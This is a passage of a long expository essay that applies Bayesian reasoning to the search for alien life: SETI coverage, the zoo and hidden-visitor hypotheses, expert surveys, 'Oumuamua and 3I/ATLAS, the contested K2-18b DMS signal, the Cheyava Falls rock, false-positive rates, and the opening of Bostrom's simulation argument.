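It also matters whether searches fail independently. If astronomers miss a signal because a transmitter is off that day, they can make up for it by observing more stars, but more radio searches won't help if no civilisation uses radio. Sandberg and colleagues call this second kind of failure systematic. If there is a 30 percent chance of it, $s$ can't rise above 0.7 however many stars astronomers search by radio, and a probability that starts at 0.5 can't fall below 0.23.

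If signals strong enough to detect often cross Earth, many should have crossed it already, which also limits how far an optimist can blame the silence on bad luck. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* calculates that even a few detectable signals today from within about 1,000 light years would imply an unrealistically large number of earlier ones that reached Earth unnoticed. The constraint is looser for signals from across the whole Milky Way.

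### How much anyone has searched

To measure how much searching astronomers have done, Wright and colleagues describe a possible radio signal by eight quantities, including its strength, frequency, bandwidth, position and how often it repeats. The "cosmic haystack" is the set of all combinations within certain bounds, such as frequencies from 10 megahertz to 115 gigahertz and distances up to about 33,000 light years. By 2018 the large radio surveys had together covered about $6 \times 10^{-18}$ of the haystack. If the haystack were the Earth's oceans, astronomers would have searched about 8,000 litres, enough to fill a large hot tub.

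More recent work has not changed the estimate much. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026) applies the same method to a planned survey with the Allen Telescope Array in California. The whole survey would cover between $5.1 \times 10^{-21}$ and $3.1 \times 10^{-20}$ of the haystack, at most about half a percent of the 2018 total.

These fractions depend on where one draws the boundaries. In Wright and colleagues' formula, doubling the maximum distance multiplies the size of the haystack by 32. *The radio search for technosignatures in the decade 2020-2030* (2019) describes an earlier estimate by Jill Tarter and colleagues, which ranged from $5 \times 10^{-26}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{-18}$, depending on whether transmitters last 100 years or 3 billion. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) recommends saying "a" haystack rather than "the" haystack, since there may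 be ways to send a message that no one has thought of.

The fraction is also not the same as $s$. *Strategies for Maximizing Detection Rate in Radio SETI* (2021) points out that the haystack gives every part equal weight, although much of it may have little or no chance of containing a signal. The number of signals matters too, because finding nothing in a small sample can be strong evidence against common signals but very weak evidence against rare ones. A hot tub filled from the sea would almost certainly contain no whales, but a single drop of the same water would contain thousands of microbes.

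For ordinary transmitters, $s$ is small. Wright and colleagues calculate that the survey of 692 stars would probably have missed a network of one-megawatt transmitters spaced about a light year apart on average, much closer together than the stars in our neighbourhood. For civilisations that consume most of a galaxy's starlight, $s$ is much larger. The silence is therefore good evidence against the most conspicuous civilisations but weak evidence against civilisations like ours.

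The last row of the table rests on a stronger claim. By most estimates, a civilisation that kept spreading from star to star would cross the galaxy in roughly 10 million years, a small fraction of the galaxy's age. In 1975 Michael Hart argued that since no aliens are here, there are probably none. Wright and colleagues object that he assumed visitors would stay permanently. People can fly across the Earth in a day or so, yet most places on Earth show no obvious sign of humans. Researchers have also done little searching for alien machines in the Solar System. So the 99.6 percent is reasonable only for someone who thinks that civilisations usually expand and that we would know if they had ever settled here.

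### Is the search worthwhile?

If $s$ is small, past searches had little chance of success. This is a good answer to people who say that SETI has already failed, but it is a weak reason to continue, because another search of the same kind would have little chance too.

The philosopher André Kukla, in *Seti* (2001), asks separately how likely extraterrestrial intelligence is to exist and whether the expected intellectual and practical benefits justify an extensive search. Cowie says that a very large investment makes little sense without reasonable confidence that there is something to find. That seems too strict. A one-in-a-thousand chance of such an important discovery could easily be worth some telescope time, though perhaps not a new telescope, since confidence matters more as the cost rises.

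The physicists Giuseppe Cocconi and Philip Morrison, who proposed listening for interstellar radio signals in 1959, ended their paper by observing that "if we never search, the chance of success is zero". The International Herald Tribune's *Anyone Out There?* (2009) calls this beyond debate. It is true, but it was equally true in 1909 of the search for Vulcan, a planet that does not exist. A better argument is that a search can teach us something even if it finds no aliens. The physicist Freeman Dyson recommended planning every search so that it would. He had in mind NASA's Viking missions, which looked for life on Mars in the 1970s and found none. He thought that advertising them as a definitive test had set back the exploration of Mars by 20 years. The equipment that one SETI project uses at the Green Bank telescope in West Virginia has also helped astronomers study fast radio bursts, brief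 flashes of radio waves from distant sources. But as *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* concedes, most radio SETI data are probably of little use for anything else.

### Civilisations that hide

Some explanations of the silence make $s$ zero. In 1973 John Ball proposed the zoo hypothesis, that other civilisations know about us but deliberately leave us alone, as if Earth were a nature reserve. If they hide perfectly, no search could find them, and the formula leaves the prior $q$ unchanged. Kipping and Wright call this the "unbounded avoidance capacity" of aliens. They argue that we can't even assign a search for such beings a 1 percent chance of success, because the figure depends on how evasive they are, and we know nothing about that.

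Silence can still make the zoo hypothesis more probable. Suppose we start with a 50 percent probability that the galaxy is empty of other civilisations, 45 percent that it has some that don't hide, and 5 percent that there is a zoo. Suppose also that our searches had a 90 percent chance of finding civilisations that don't hide. After finding nothing, we should raise the probability of a zoo to about 8 percent and that of an empty galaxy to about 84 percent. The search leaves the zoo a tenth as probable as an empty galaxy, as it was before, so anyone who now thinks the zoo is the more probable of the two must have thought so already.

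There are also reasons to start with a low figure. Sandberg and colleagues point out that hiding explains the silence only if it is extremely reliable. If 1,000 civilisations each had an independent 99 percent chance of staying hidden, the chance that all of them would is about 1 in 23,000. *Strategies and Advice for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* criticises many such explanations for attributing to every alien species a behaviour that isn't even universal among humans. A zoo in which one powerful civilisation makes all the others comply doesn't require each of them to hide independently, but it does require a reason for that civilisation to care so much about leaving us alone.

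Some versions of the zoo hypothesis can be tested. João Pedro de Magalhães proposed in 2016 that we put an invitation to make contact into our ordinary broadcasts, since anyone watching us closely would receive it. Silence would be evidence only against keepers who would answer an invitation. A thorough search of the Solar System for probes would test the version in which the keepers watch from nearby with machines we could recognise. These tests are worthwhile, but they work only on versions specific enough to fail them. An explanation can also go further and claim that the sky itself is a deception. *Fermi's Paradox* (2009) calls explanations that reject a straightforward reading of what we observe "solipsist", and finds that they offer nothing substantial to people planning a search.

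In *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, Lane (2025) defends the idea that an alien civilisation is active on Earth now, and he thinks academics should stop treating it as taboo. He starts from an estimate that a civilisation could have arisen by now on at least 2.8 million planets in the galaxy, and argues that biologists no longer have good reason to think complex life is rare. He thinks any civilisation that reached us would probably be much older than ours. Whatever its ultimate goals, it would need to survive and acquire resources, so it would want to know about possible rivals. Its best strategy would be to watch them secretly and destroy them before they became dangerous. He adds that hidden aliens are less surprising given the zoo hypothesis or the "dark forest" hypothesis, in which civilisations keep quiet for fear of each other.

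Lane's reasoning answers one common objection, that no one would cross interstellar space just to hide from us. Secret surveillance is a coherent motive, and humans practise it. Lane considers a hypothesis rational if it contradicts no well-established fact or theory, isn't highly improbable for other reasons, and explains otherwise unexplained evidence. He thinks his hypothesis meets this test, partly because some reliable witnesses have reported unexplained things in the sky.

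The second condition is the hardest to meet. A civilisation could have arisen on any of the 2.8 million planets if life started there and became complex, but Cowie gives good reasons for saying that nobody knows how often that happens. Lane cites recent laboratory work that has removed apparent obstacles to the origin of life. This should raise the probability somewhat, but the whole sequence could still be unlikely even though chemists have shown that several of its steps are possible.

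The third condition conflicts with the visitors' secrecy. Sightings support the hypothesis only if the visitors hide well enough to avoid clear recordings but not well enough to avoid being noticed, and Lane would need some reason to expect this apart from the sightings. Such a reason would make the hypothesis testable, since more and better cameras should then produce better evidence. Lane concludes only that investigators should consider alien visitors when the evidence in a particular case warrants it. One can accept this and still think the hypothesis very improbable.

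### What the experts think

Between February and June 2024, Peter Vickers and ten others surveyed scientists about alien life and reported the results in *Surveys of the scientific community on the existence of extraterrestrial life*. Of the 521 astrobiologists who replied to the first survey, 86.6 percent agreed that at least basic life probably exists elsewhere in the universe, and under 2 percent disagreed. In two further surveys of astrobiologists, 67.4 percent agreed that complex life probably does, while 58.2 percent agreed and 10.2 percent disagreed that life at least as intelligent as us probably does.

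Astrobiology may attract people who already believe in alien life, so Vickers and colleagues also put the question about basic life to scientists in other fields. Of the 534 who replied, 88.4 percent agreed. Physicists and biologists gave similar answers. However, fewer than half of the scientists contacted replied to any of the surveys, so enthusiasts could still be over-represented.

The 58.2 percent figure is the share of astrobiologists who think intelligent alien life likely, not the probability that it exists. The question was about the whole universe, which may be infinite. If it is, and if conditions like ours keep recurring, then intelligence almost certainly exists elsewhere, even if its chance of arising on any one planet is minute. An astrobiologist could therefore agree with the statement and also think that we are alone in the observable universe.

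Vickers and colleagues base confidence on both the level of agreement and the strength of the evidence, following a scheme from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. They conclude that the survey justifies at least moderate, but not high, confidence in basic life. When an anonymous reviewer objected that there is effectively no evidence, Vickers and colleagues replied that indirect evidence counts too, and that a panel of four people at the UK Centre for Astrobiology had given the evidence 7 out of 10 after about 20 minutes of discussion. That score seems generous, even though the panel was judging the claim that life is likely, which is weaker than the claim that it exists. The indirect evidence is mainly what Cowie examined: the number of planets, the water, the ingredients and the early start.

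A survey of opinion is meta-empirical evidence, and Dawid's conditions help to assess its strength. Agreement among scientists would support the existence of alien life if it were more likely in a universe where such life exists. Climate scientists who use different instruments and methods can reach the same answer separately, and would be unlikely to do so if it were wrong. Astrobiologists all rely on the same few facts, which they would have whether or not life exists elsewhere. Their agreement is a good sign that competent people find the indirect evidence persuasive, but it adds little to that evidence, however many of them agree. The track record isn't reassuring either. Kipping and Wright quote the astronomer William Herschel, who wrote in 1780 of the "almost absolute certainty" that the Moon was inhabited.

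Nielsen (2025) observes in *The Rest is Silence* that our current data fit a universe full of life as well as one in which Earth is the only living planet. Further exploration can distinguish between these possibilities, whereas no observation could distinguish between two theories that agree about everything observable. The most useful discovery within reach may be a microbe on Mars or in the ocean under the ice of Europa, one of Jupiter's moons, provided that biologists could show it had an origin separate from ours. No selection effect would account for such a microbe, since we could exist without it. If life had started twice around one star, the extremely low rates for the origin of life that make up half of Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's bell curve would become very hard to believe. Intelligence might still be rare, but astronomers would have a much better reason to keep listening for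 signals.

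## Reported signs of alien life and technology

Astronomers have sometimes found oddities in their data that aliens might explain. They then have to decide, as Le Verrier did with Uranus and Mercury, whether an oddity is good evidence for a cause that no one has seen. Since 2017 some astronomers have suggested that two objects from interstellar space might be alien machines. In 2025 researchers reported possible traces of life on a distant planet and in a Martian rock.

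### 'Oumuamua

In October 2017 the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii detected an object moving too fast for the Sun's gravity to hold it. Astronomers named it 'Oumuamua. It was the first interstellar object they had seen in the Solar System, and it was already leaving. It never appeared as more than a point of light, so astronomers had to infer its nature from its brightness and its path.

Most astronomers think 'Oumuamua was a comet or asteroid from another planetary system. *Arguing About Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Cowie 2022) describes three difficulties for this view. First, Pan-STARRS had searched so little of the sky that finding such an object was either very lucky or a sign that these objects are far more common than theorists had predicted. Second, its brightness rose and fell sharply as it turned, which suggests a strange shape, probably either a cigar about six times as long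 as it was wide or a flat disc. Third, and most seriously, something besides gravity was pushing it away from the Sun. Comets often get such a push when sunlight turns their ice into gas, but the gas and dust usually form a visible tail. 'Oumuamua had no tail, and the Spitzer space telescope found none of the carbon gases that astronomers expected.

Avi Loeb, an astronomer at Harvard, proposed that sunlight pushed 'Oumuamua. The push weakened with the square of the distance from the Sun, as sunlight does. At the Earth's distance, sunlight presses on a surface that absorbs it with a force of about 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ newtons per square metre. 'Oumuamua's extra acceleration, scaled to that distance, was about 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ metres per second squared. Dividing the force by the acceleration gives a mass of about 0.9 kilograms for each square metre facing the Sun. A sheet of rock that light would be less than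 half a millimetre thick. No one knows of such a natural object, but engineers have built solar sails, thin sheets that sunlight pushes through space. Loeb concluded that 'Oumuamua was an alien artefact, perhaps a sail.

He also put the chance that a comet would have 'Oumuamua's shape, rotation and brightness at one in a million. He multiplied this by one in a thousand for its steady spin, which escaping gas should have disturbed, and by another one in a thousand for its smooth acceleration, which gave one in a trillion. Multiplying the chances assumes the features are independent, but one unfamiliar cause might produce several of them. For example, gas that seeped out gently and evenly could leave the spin steady and the acceleration smooth.

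A team of specialists replied in 2019 that 'Oumuamua's properties were consistent with a natural origin. They suggested that it released mostly water vapour, which the telescopes could not have detected, and very little carbon, with about ten times less carbon dioxide than in any known comet. They listed the object's shape, rotation and origin as open questions. Cowie points out that this doesn't answer Loeb, who had called a natural explanation extremely improbable, not impossible. The team's more direct objection was that a sail has to keep facing the Sun to get a smooth push, and 'Oumuamua was tumbling.

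### What Loeb's argument needs

Cowie thinks the critics were right to reject the hypothesis but left out the best reasons. Loeb has to show that natural explanations are unpromising and that an alien artefact is a more promising one. An artefact is a good explanation only if it would account for the observations and there was a fair chance of encountering one. Cowie gives the example of coming home and hearing church music, which his grandfather loved. His grandfather's presence would explain the music perfectly, but it isn't a good explanation because his grandfather died long ago.

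No one knows the chance of encountering an alien sail. It depends on what alien civilisations launch and on how common they are, which could be anywhere in an enormous range. Cowie imagines that a million planets have each launched a probe like Voyager 2. We would probably still never meet one, because the probes are tiny and the galaxy is vast. But on equally reasonable assumptions, some civilisations might launch millions of huge craft.

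Loeb has cited 2020 SO, an object that also had an unexplained push and no tail, and that turned out to be an old rocket booster. This shows that sunlight's effect on an object's path can reveal that the object is thin and artificial. But astronomers already knew that people had left boosters in space, and they don't know of any alien sails.

The unknown prior undermines the argument whether Loeb is comparing explanations or eliminating them. If he is comparing them, he can't say that an artefact is the better explanation without some idea of how probable it was to begin with. Cowie warns that this doesn't make the two explanations equally good, since ignorance about one is no reason to call the odds fifty-fifty. Loeb describes his reasoning as elimination and quotes Sherlock Holmes's rule that what remains after eliminating the impossible must be true. But he had shown only that natural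 explanations were improbable, and an artefact could be even more improbable.

Cowie also argues that the list of natural explanations was probably incomplete. Astronomers know little about small bodies from other planetary systems and have rarely studied objects of this size even in our own. The astronomer Karen Meech gave him the example of Pan, a small moon of Saturn. When people first saw its bizarre shape, no one had a theory of how it could have formed, but simulations later reproduced the shape.

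An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose the first interstellar object anyone saw had a one-in-a-million chance of being an alien sail, and that a sail would certainly look like 'Oumuamua. If a natural object had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of looking like that, the probability that 'Oumuamua is a sail is over 99.999 percent. But suppose there was also a one-in-a-thousand chance that most interstellar objects are of some natural kind no one had thought of, and that a tenth of those would look like 'Oumuamua. A natural object then had a one-in-10,000 chance of looking like that, and the probability of a sail is only about 1 percent. Loeb's one-in-a-trillion figure covers familiar kinds of comet, so it doesn't account for this possibility.

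One objection is that this gives Loeb's critics a blank cheque to dismiss any evidence of aliens by appealing to natural causes that no one has thought of, which would make the natural view unfalsifiable. Cowie accepts that they get a blank cheque "to some degree", but thinks this is justified because scientists have often found natural explanations for supposed signs of alien life. He denies that it makes the natural view unfalsifiable. How much one should allow for unknown causes depends on how well people understand the subject. Engineers investigating a collapsed bridge should allow little, and astronomers should allow less as they learn more about small bodies. Cowie's answer is stronger if critics say how much they are allowing. Strong enough evidence could overcome an allowance of one in a thousand, but not if critics raised the allowance with each new piece of evidence.

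### Hydrogen, and a third interstellar object

In 2023 Jennifer Bergner and Darryl Seligman proposed a new natural explanation in *Nature*. As an icy body drifts between the stars, cosmic rays break up some of its water molecules, and hydrogen collects in the ice. When the body nears the Sun, the ice warms and its molecules rearrange, releasing the hydrogen. The escaping gas pushes the body, but the telescopes that observed 'Oumuamua couldn't have detected hydrogen. Little dust comes off, because the ice doesn't have to evaporate. Ordinary comets are so much larger that the same process would hardly affect their motion.

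Loeb and Thiem Hoang replied that the calculation had left out how much the escaping hydrogen would cool the surface. They estimated that the surface would be about nine times colder, so too little ice would warm enough to release the hydrogen required. The proposal also doesn't explain the object's shape.

The hydrogen explanation partly supports Cowie. It appeared after he wrote and needs only ordinary ice, so the list of natural explanations was incomplete when Loeb calculated his one in a trillion. But it was partly foreseen, since Seligman and Gregory Laughlin had suggested in 2020 that 'Oumuamua was made of frozen hydrogen. The new explanation may also be wrong, and 'Oumuamua is now too far away for anyone to check, so the best evidence will come from similar objects. Astronomers have identified more than a dozen small bodies in the Solar System, known as dark comets, that accelerate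 without a visible tail. Whatever pushes them, they make 'Oumuamua's behavior less surprising for a natural object.

In July 2025 a telescope in Chile found 3I/ATLAS, the third known interstellar object. Within weeks Loeb and two co-authors suggested that it might be alien technology, although Loeb said it was by far most likely natural. One of their reasons was that its path lay within five degrees of the plane in which the planets orbit, though it moved in the opposite direction. A randomly oriented path has about a 0.2 percent chance of doing this. But a path in the same direction as the planets would have seemed just as suspicious, and counting both doubles the chance. An object also has many other features that could have looked odd, so it isn't surprising that some of them did.

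Unlike 'Oumuamua, 3I/ATLAS had a visible cloud of gas and dust. The cloud contained an unusually high proportion of carbon dioxide, but the object behaved like a comet. NASA announced in November 2025 that it was a comet, and a search with the Green Bank radio telescope the next month found no artificial signal. Loeb continued to list anomalies, but few other astronomers doubt that it is a comet. The sail hypothesis was supported mainly by the absence of gas around 'Oumuamua, whereas anyone who thinks 3I/ATLAS is a machine has to explain why it would give off gas and dust like a comet.

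### The gases on K2-18b

K2-18b is a planet 124 light years away, 8.6 times as massive as Earth and 2.6 times as wide. It orbits a small red star at a distance where water might be liquid. When it passes in front of the star, some starlight shines through the planet's atmosphere, and each gas absorbs particular wavelengths. In 2023 a team led by Nikku Madhusudhan at Cambridge used the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) to detect methane and carbon dioxide in its atmosphere. They suggested that K2-18b was a "hycean" world, with an ocean beneath a hydrogen atmosphere, though others think it is more like a small Neptune with no habitable surface. They also saw a weak hint of dimethyl sulfide (DMS), a gas that on Earth comes mainly from marine plankton.

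JWST observed the planet again in April 2024 at longer, mid-infrared wavelengths, during a single 2.7-hour crossing. Madhusudhan, Constantinou and colleagues (2025), in *New Constraints on DMS and DMDS in the Atmosphere of K2-18 b*, reported evidence at 3 sigma for DMS, the related gas dimethyl disulfide (DMDS), or both. They estimated that at least one of the gases made up more than ten parts per million of the atmosphere, thousands of times its level on Earth. The University of Cambridge's *Strongest hints yet of biological activity outside the solar system* explained 3 sigma as a 0.3 percent probability that the observations occurred by chance.

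According to a later paper by the Cambridge group, the K2-18 b result corresponds to a Bayes factor of roughly 20, which means that the data were about 20 times as probable on a model with the gases as on one without them. Someone who had given the gases a 1 percent chance should have moved to about 17 percent, so the result does not mean that there is only a 0.3 percent chance that the gases are absent. Astronomy's *K2-18 b could have dimethyl sulfide in its air* adds that such statistics don't account for the model being wrong or another chemical mimicking the gas.

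Other astronomers soon raised both possibilities. *K2-18b Does Not Meet The Standards of Evidence For Life* (Stevenson, Lustig-Yaeger and colleagues, 2025) traced the signal to the instrument. The detector spreads the light over rows of pixels, and astronomers average neighbouring rows to reduce noise. Before averaging, the measured dimming of the star differed between neighbouring rows by an average of 663 parts per million, while the features in the published spectrum were only about 250 parts per million. Averaging an odd number of rows, or five rows or fewer, could create false features. The Cambridge team had averaged between 5 and 12 rows at a time. When Stevenson and colleagues averaged eight rows at a time throughout, 87.5 percent of their analyses did not favour DMS or DMDS.

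Luque and colleagues (2025), in *Insufficient evidence for DMS and DMDS in the atmosphere of K2-18 b*, combined all the JWST data and found the mid-infrared features implausibly large. Features that large would require an atmosphere puffed up by heat. The mid-infrared data alone implied a temperature of 422 kelvin, with an uncertainty of about 140 kelvin either way. That doesn't really conflict with the upper limit of 380 kelvin, which the planet's hottest point would reach if the planet had no atmosphere and reflected no light, and the instrumental noise is a more serious problem than the temperature.

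Several other gases also fit the data. Tsai, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Three outstanding physical questions for K2-18 b and other temperate sub-Neptunes*, describe one analysis in which propyne, a simple hydrocarbon, fit better than DMS. In another, which used new near-infrared observations, adding DMS to the model gave a Bayes factor of only 1.3, practically no evidence. Their own simulations account for the planet's atmosphere without an ocean or DMS, though *A Hycean Interpretation of K2-18b Supported by Photochemical Atmospheric Compositional* (2026) still argues that the planet has an ocean. Even a confirmed detection of DMS would not be a sure sign of life, since researchers have found it in a comet and in interstellar gas.

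In the Cambridge group's latest reply, *A Homogeneous Survey of JWST MIRI Transmission Spectra of 10 Exoplanets*, Binet, Madhusudhan and colleagues (2026) compare K2-18b with nine other planets that JWST has observed with the same instrument. They argue that instrumental noise should produce similar features in every planet's spectrum, and that random noise should not produce matching features. But they found that the spectra of K2-18b and two other temperate planets, TOI-732 c and TOI-270 d, resemble each other but not those of the other seven, which are too hot or too large to be habitable. They conclude that the features are probably real and that, depending on the planet, between two and ten complex molecules could each explain them.

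This is a reasonable reply to the charge of noise, but it weakens the case for life. DMS, diethyl sulfide and chloroethane were the only three molecules that passed the threshold in every version of the K2-18b data, but TOI-270 d shows no sign of DMS. If all three temperate planets have similar features, either all three are inhabited or planets of this kind have some chemistry that no one yet understands. The second seems more likely. The Cambridge group had estimated that 16 to 24 more hours of observation might bring the K2-18b result to 5 sigma, but of the ten planets, only TOI-270 d has another mid-infrared observation planned.

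### The spots on Cheyava Falls

NASA's Perseverance rover found the other possible sign of life in Jezero Crater on Mars, in a mudstone nicknamed Cheyava Falls that has pale, dark-rimmed "leopard spots". Hurowitz and colleagues (2025) reported in *Redox driven mineral and organic associations in Jezero Crater* that mudstones in the area contain organic carbon and small nodules and spots rich in two minerals, probably vivianite (an iron phosphate) and greigite (an iron sulfide). The carbon seems to have taken part in the reactions that formed these minerals after the mud settled.

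On Earth, microbes often cause such reactions. Scientific American's *This Rock May Hold Proof of Life on Mars* explains that vivianite often forms in lake and coastal sediments where microbes use iron for energy, and that greigite tends to form where they break down sulfate. The same minerals can form without life at high temperatures, so the case for life depends a good deal on whether the rock was ever hot. According to The Planetary Society's *A biosignature on Mars?*, the rover's scientists found no particularly strong evidence for any of the non-biological processes they considered. NASA's project scientist, Katie Stack Morgan, called non-biological explanations "less likely" but said the team could not rule them out.

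No one seriously doubts that the spots on Mars exist, so this evidence avoids the first problem with K2-18b, but it is uncertain what made them. Perseverance drilled a sample, and laboratories on Earth could examine its minerals and organic matter far more closely than a rover can. But the sample is still on Mars, and in January 2026 the US Congress ended funding for NASA's existing plan to bring it back.

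### Why false positives matter most

Applying Bayes' theorem to a reported sign of life requires the prior probability that the place has or had life, the probability that a place with life would show the sign, and the false-positive rate, which is the probability that a lifeless place would show it. *False Positives And The Challenge Of Testing The Alien Hypothesis* (Foote et al., 2022) points out that a confident claim requires either a very low false-positive rate or strong prior reasons to expect life in that environment. The table gives the probability of life after the sign appears, assuming a place with life would certainly show it.

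| Prior probability of life | 10% false-positive rate | 1% false-positive rate | 0.01% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 50% |

If only half of the places with life would show the sign, the odds of life would halve, a small change next to the differences between the columns. The prior matters as much as the false-positive rate, but researchers can do little to improve their estimate of it until they find life somewhere or learn how it starts. They can study false positives now, by working out which signs lifeless planets and rocks can produce.

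Better telescopes reduce false positives from random noise but not those from unknown chemistry. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lifeless planet has a 0.3 percent chance of showing a gas because of random noise and a 5 percent chance of really having it because of unknown chemistry. If the prior probability of life is 1 percent, detecting the gas raises the probability to 16 percent. More observations that practically eliminate random noise would raise it only to 17 percent. So reaching 5 sigma would settle much less about life on K2-18b than it did about the Higgs boson, because physicists had a theory of what else could produce the Higgs signal.

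The best way to measure a false-positive rate would be to look for the same sign on many planets known to be lifeless. Binet and colleagues' seven uninhabitable planets are too few to do this well, because finding nothing on seven planets is compatible with a rate as high as 35 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Those planets are also hotter or larger than K2-18b, so their chemistry may be quite different. No temperate planet like K2-18b is known to be lifeless.

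### How much of the ground has anyone covered?

Vickers, Cowie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence of Life Detection*, doubt that anyone can yet responsibly put a number on the false-positive rate, because there may be non-biological causes that no one has thought of. They give several examples of scientists who moved too quickly from "no known non-biological explanation" to "probably life". In the 1950s William Sinton saw features in the light from Mars that he attributed to vegetation, but they came from deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in the Earth's atmosphere. In 1996 researchers argued that the features of a Martian meteorite, taken together, were evidence of ancient microbes, but other scientists gradually found ways to explain them without life. In 2016 geologists ruled out the non-biological causes they knew of and announced that microbes had built structures in Greenland 3.7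 billion years ago, but two years later another team proposed a new non-biological explanation.

Oxygen once seemed a reliable sign of life, until researchers found several ways for it to build up on a lifeless planet. When astronomers reported phosphine on Venus in 2020, they knew of no way it could form on a rocky planet without life. Nautilus reports that scientists have since proposed several, including one that starts with volcanoes, and still disagree about whether the phosphine is there.

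Vickers and colleagues therefore want scientists to consider how thoroughly they have explored the possible explanations. They describe a spectrum from no search to decades of work by many teams, at which point the reasoning becomes Dawid's no-alternatives argument. They think the search for other explanations has barely begun for most signs of life. The strongest candidate may be plentiful oxygen and methane on the same planet, because the two gases destroy each other and would run out unless something kept replacing them. Even in that case, Vickers and colleagues think the present lack of another explanation reflects the limits of our knowledge more than the limits of what is possible.

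This creates a problem for the Confidence of Life Detection (CoLD) scale, which NASA scientists proposed in 2021 to help researchers explain such findings to the public. It has seven levels:

1. Researchers detect a possible sign of life.
2. They rule out contamination.
3. They show or predict that life could produce the sign in that environment.
4. They show that all known non-biological sources are implausible there.
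5. They find a second, independent sign of life.
6. Further observations rule out other explanations that people proposed after the announcement.
7. Independent observations confirm how the supposed life was predicted to behave.

K2-18b has not securely reached level 1. The Martian rock easily passes that level, and its discoverers' discussion of non-biological processes is the kind of work that level 4 requires. But Vickers and colleagues object that level 4 can mean almost anything. Reaching it should make scientists very confident if they have thoroughly explored the possible non-biological sources, but should hardly affect their confidence if they know of only two and have ruled out both. A later framework, which Stevenson and colleagues applied to K2-18b, asks five questions instead of using a scale: whether the signal is real, whether researchers have identified it correctly, whether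 something other than life could produce it, whether life would be likely to produce it there, and whether there is independent evidence. This framework has the same problem unless the answer to the third question allows for sources that no one has thought of.

Vickers and colleagues admit that scientists can seldom say what fraction of the possible explanations they have explored, because no one has a complete list of non-biological causes. They recommend the climate panel's scheme of rating evidence and agreement together, which Vickers later applied to the 2024 surveys on alien life. Under this scheme, differences in how cautious experts are about unknown causes would show up as disagreement. Before experts have examined a claim, the right answer would be that it is too soon to say. For the Greenland structures, confidence would have gone from undefined in 2016 to low after 2018.

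This is sensible advice about when to make announcements, but it doesn't remove the difficult judgement. An expert who reports "medium confidence" that a gas comes from life must already have a rough idea of how often something else would produce it. Giving that estimate as a number at least lets others see and dispute it. Experts who agree may also all have overlooked the same non-biological process.

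### What astrobiologists thought

Vickers and his colleagues surveyed hundreds of astrobiologists within days of each of the two announcements in 2025. They asked whether scientists had probably found extraterrestrial life.

| Response | K2-18b | Cheyava Falls |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 6.6% | 15.1% |
| Neutral | 28.0% | 40.3% |
| Disagreed, including strongly | 65.4% | 44.6% |
| Strongly disagreed | 35.1% | 11.1% |

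Few respondents accepted either claim, although most astrobiologists in the 2024 surveys thought that life probably exists elsewhere. The two views are consistent because the question about life elsewhere covered the whole universe.

Vickers emphasises the fall in strong disagreement. He suggests that respondents were more open to the Martian claim, though they did not endorse it, because the rover could study the rock directly. Most of the detailed criticism of the K2-18b result appeared only after the survey, and it supported the respondents' caution. But by the standard that Vickers and colleagues set in 2023, agreement counts only after experts have had time to examine a claim, and a few days is not long enough. The surveys recorded first impressions, which past false alarms probably influenced a good deal. Repeating the surveys now would show how far the later analyses have changed people's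 minds.

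## Simulators and distant superintelligences: minds inferred by argument alone

People who disagree about alien civilisations can look for evidence with telescopes, but some writers have inferred other minds without any search, from premises about computing, the size of the universe and how rational agents make decisions. The best known are simulators, who would be running our world as a computer program. Others are superintelligences, minds far more capable than ours, which may be too far away for any signal to pass between us.

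### Bostrom's three possibilities

In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?*. He assumed that a computer running the right program would be conscious, and asked what a civilisation could do with the most powerful computers that physics allows. He estimated that one computer with the mass of a planet could simulate every thought humans have ever had, using less than a millionth of its capacity for one second. He called civilisations with such technology posthuman. An ancestor simulation is such a civilisation's simulation of its own earlier history, including conscious people.

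Let $f_P$ be the fraction of civilisations at our level that become posthuman, $\bar N$ the average number of ancestor simulations that a posthuman civilisation runs, and $\bar H$ the average number of people who live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. If each simulation also contains about $\bar H$ people, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is

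$$f_{\text{sim}} = \frac{f_P\,\bar N\,\bar H}{f_P\,\bar N\,\bar H + \bar H} = \frac{f_P\,\bar N}{f_P\,\bar N + 1}$$

Suppose that only one civilisation in 1,000 becomes posthuman, and that only one posthuman civilisation in 1,000 runs ancestor simulations, but that each of those runs 100 million. Then $\bar N$ is 100,000, $f_P\bar N$ is 100, and 99 percent of people like us live in simulations. The fraction is small only if $f_P$ or $\bar N$ is tiny, so Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true:

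1. Almost no civilisations at our level become posthuman.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisations run a significant number of ancestor simulations.
3. Almost all people with experiences like ours live in simulations.

Bostrom does not conclude that we live in a simulation, since either of the first two possibilities may be true instead. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) says there is no very strong evidence for or against any of the three. He gives the third a "substantial probability" but usually declines to name a figure, though *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* cites his earlier estimate of around 20 percent. He observes that many people accept the argument and find it obvious which possibility is true, but they pick different ones.

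Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki repaired a gap in the original version in 2011. The formula uses the same average population for every kind of civilisation. If one civilisation in 100 runs 1,000 simulations, the formula implies that 91 percent of people are simulated. But if the other 99 civilisations each had 100 times as many people at this early stage, the true figure would be about 9 percent. The argument therefore also needs the assumption that such populations don't differ by an astronomical factor, which seems reasonable.

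### From a fraction to a probability

Even if 99 percent of people like us live in simulations, you need a further premise to conclude that you probably do. Bostrom calls this premise the bland indifference principle. If you know that a fraction $x$ of people with your kind of experiences live in simulations, and you have no other evidence about which group you are in, then your probability of living in one should be $x$. He gives the analogy of a stretch of DNA that has no noticeable effects. If 30 percent of people carry it and you haven't been tested, your probability of carrying it should be 30 percent. He also points out that if almost all people were simulated and everyone guessed that they were, almost everyone would be right.

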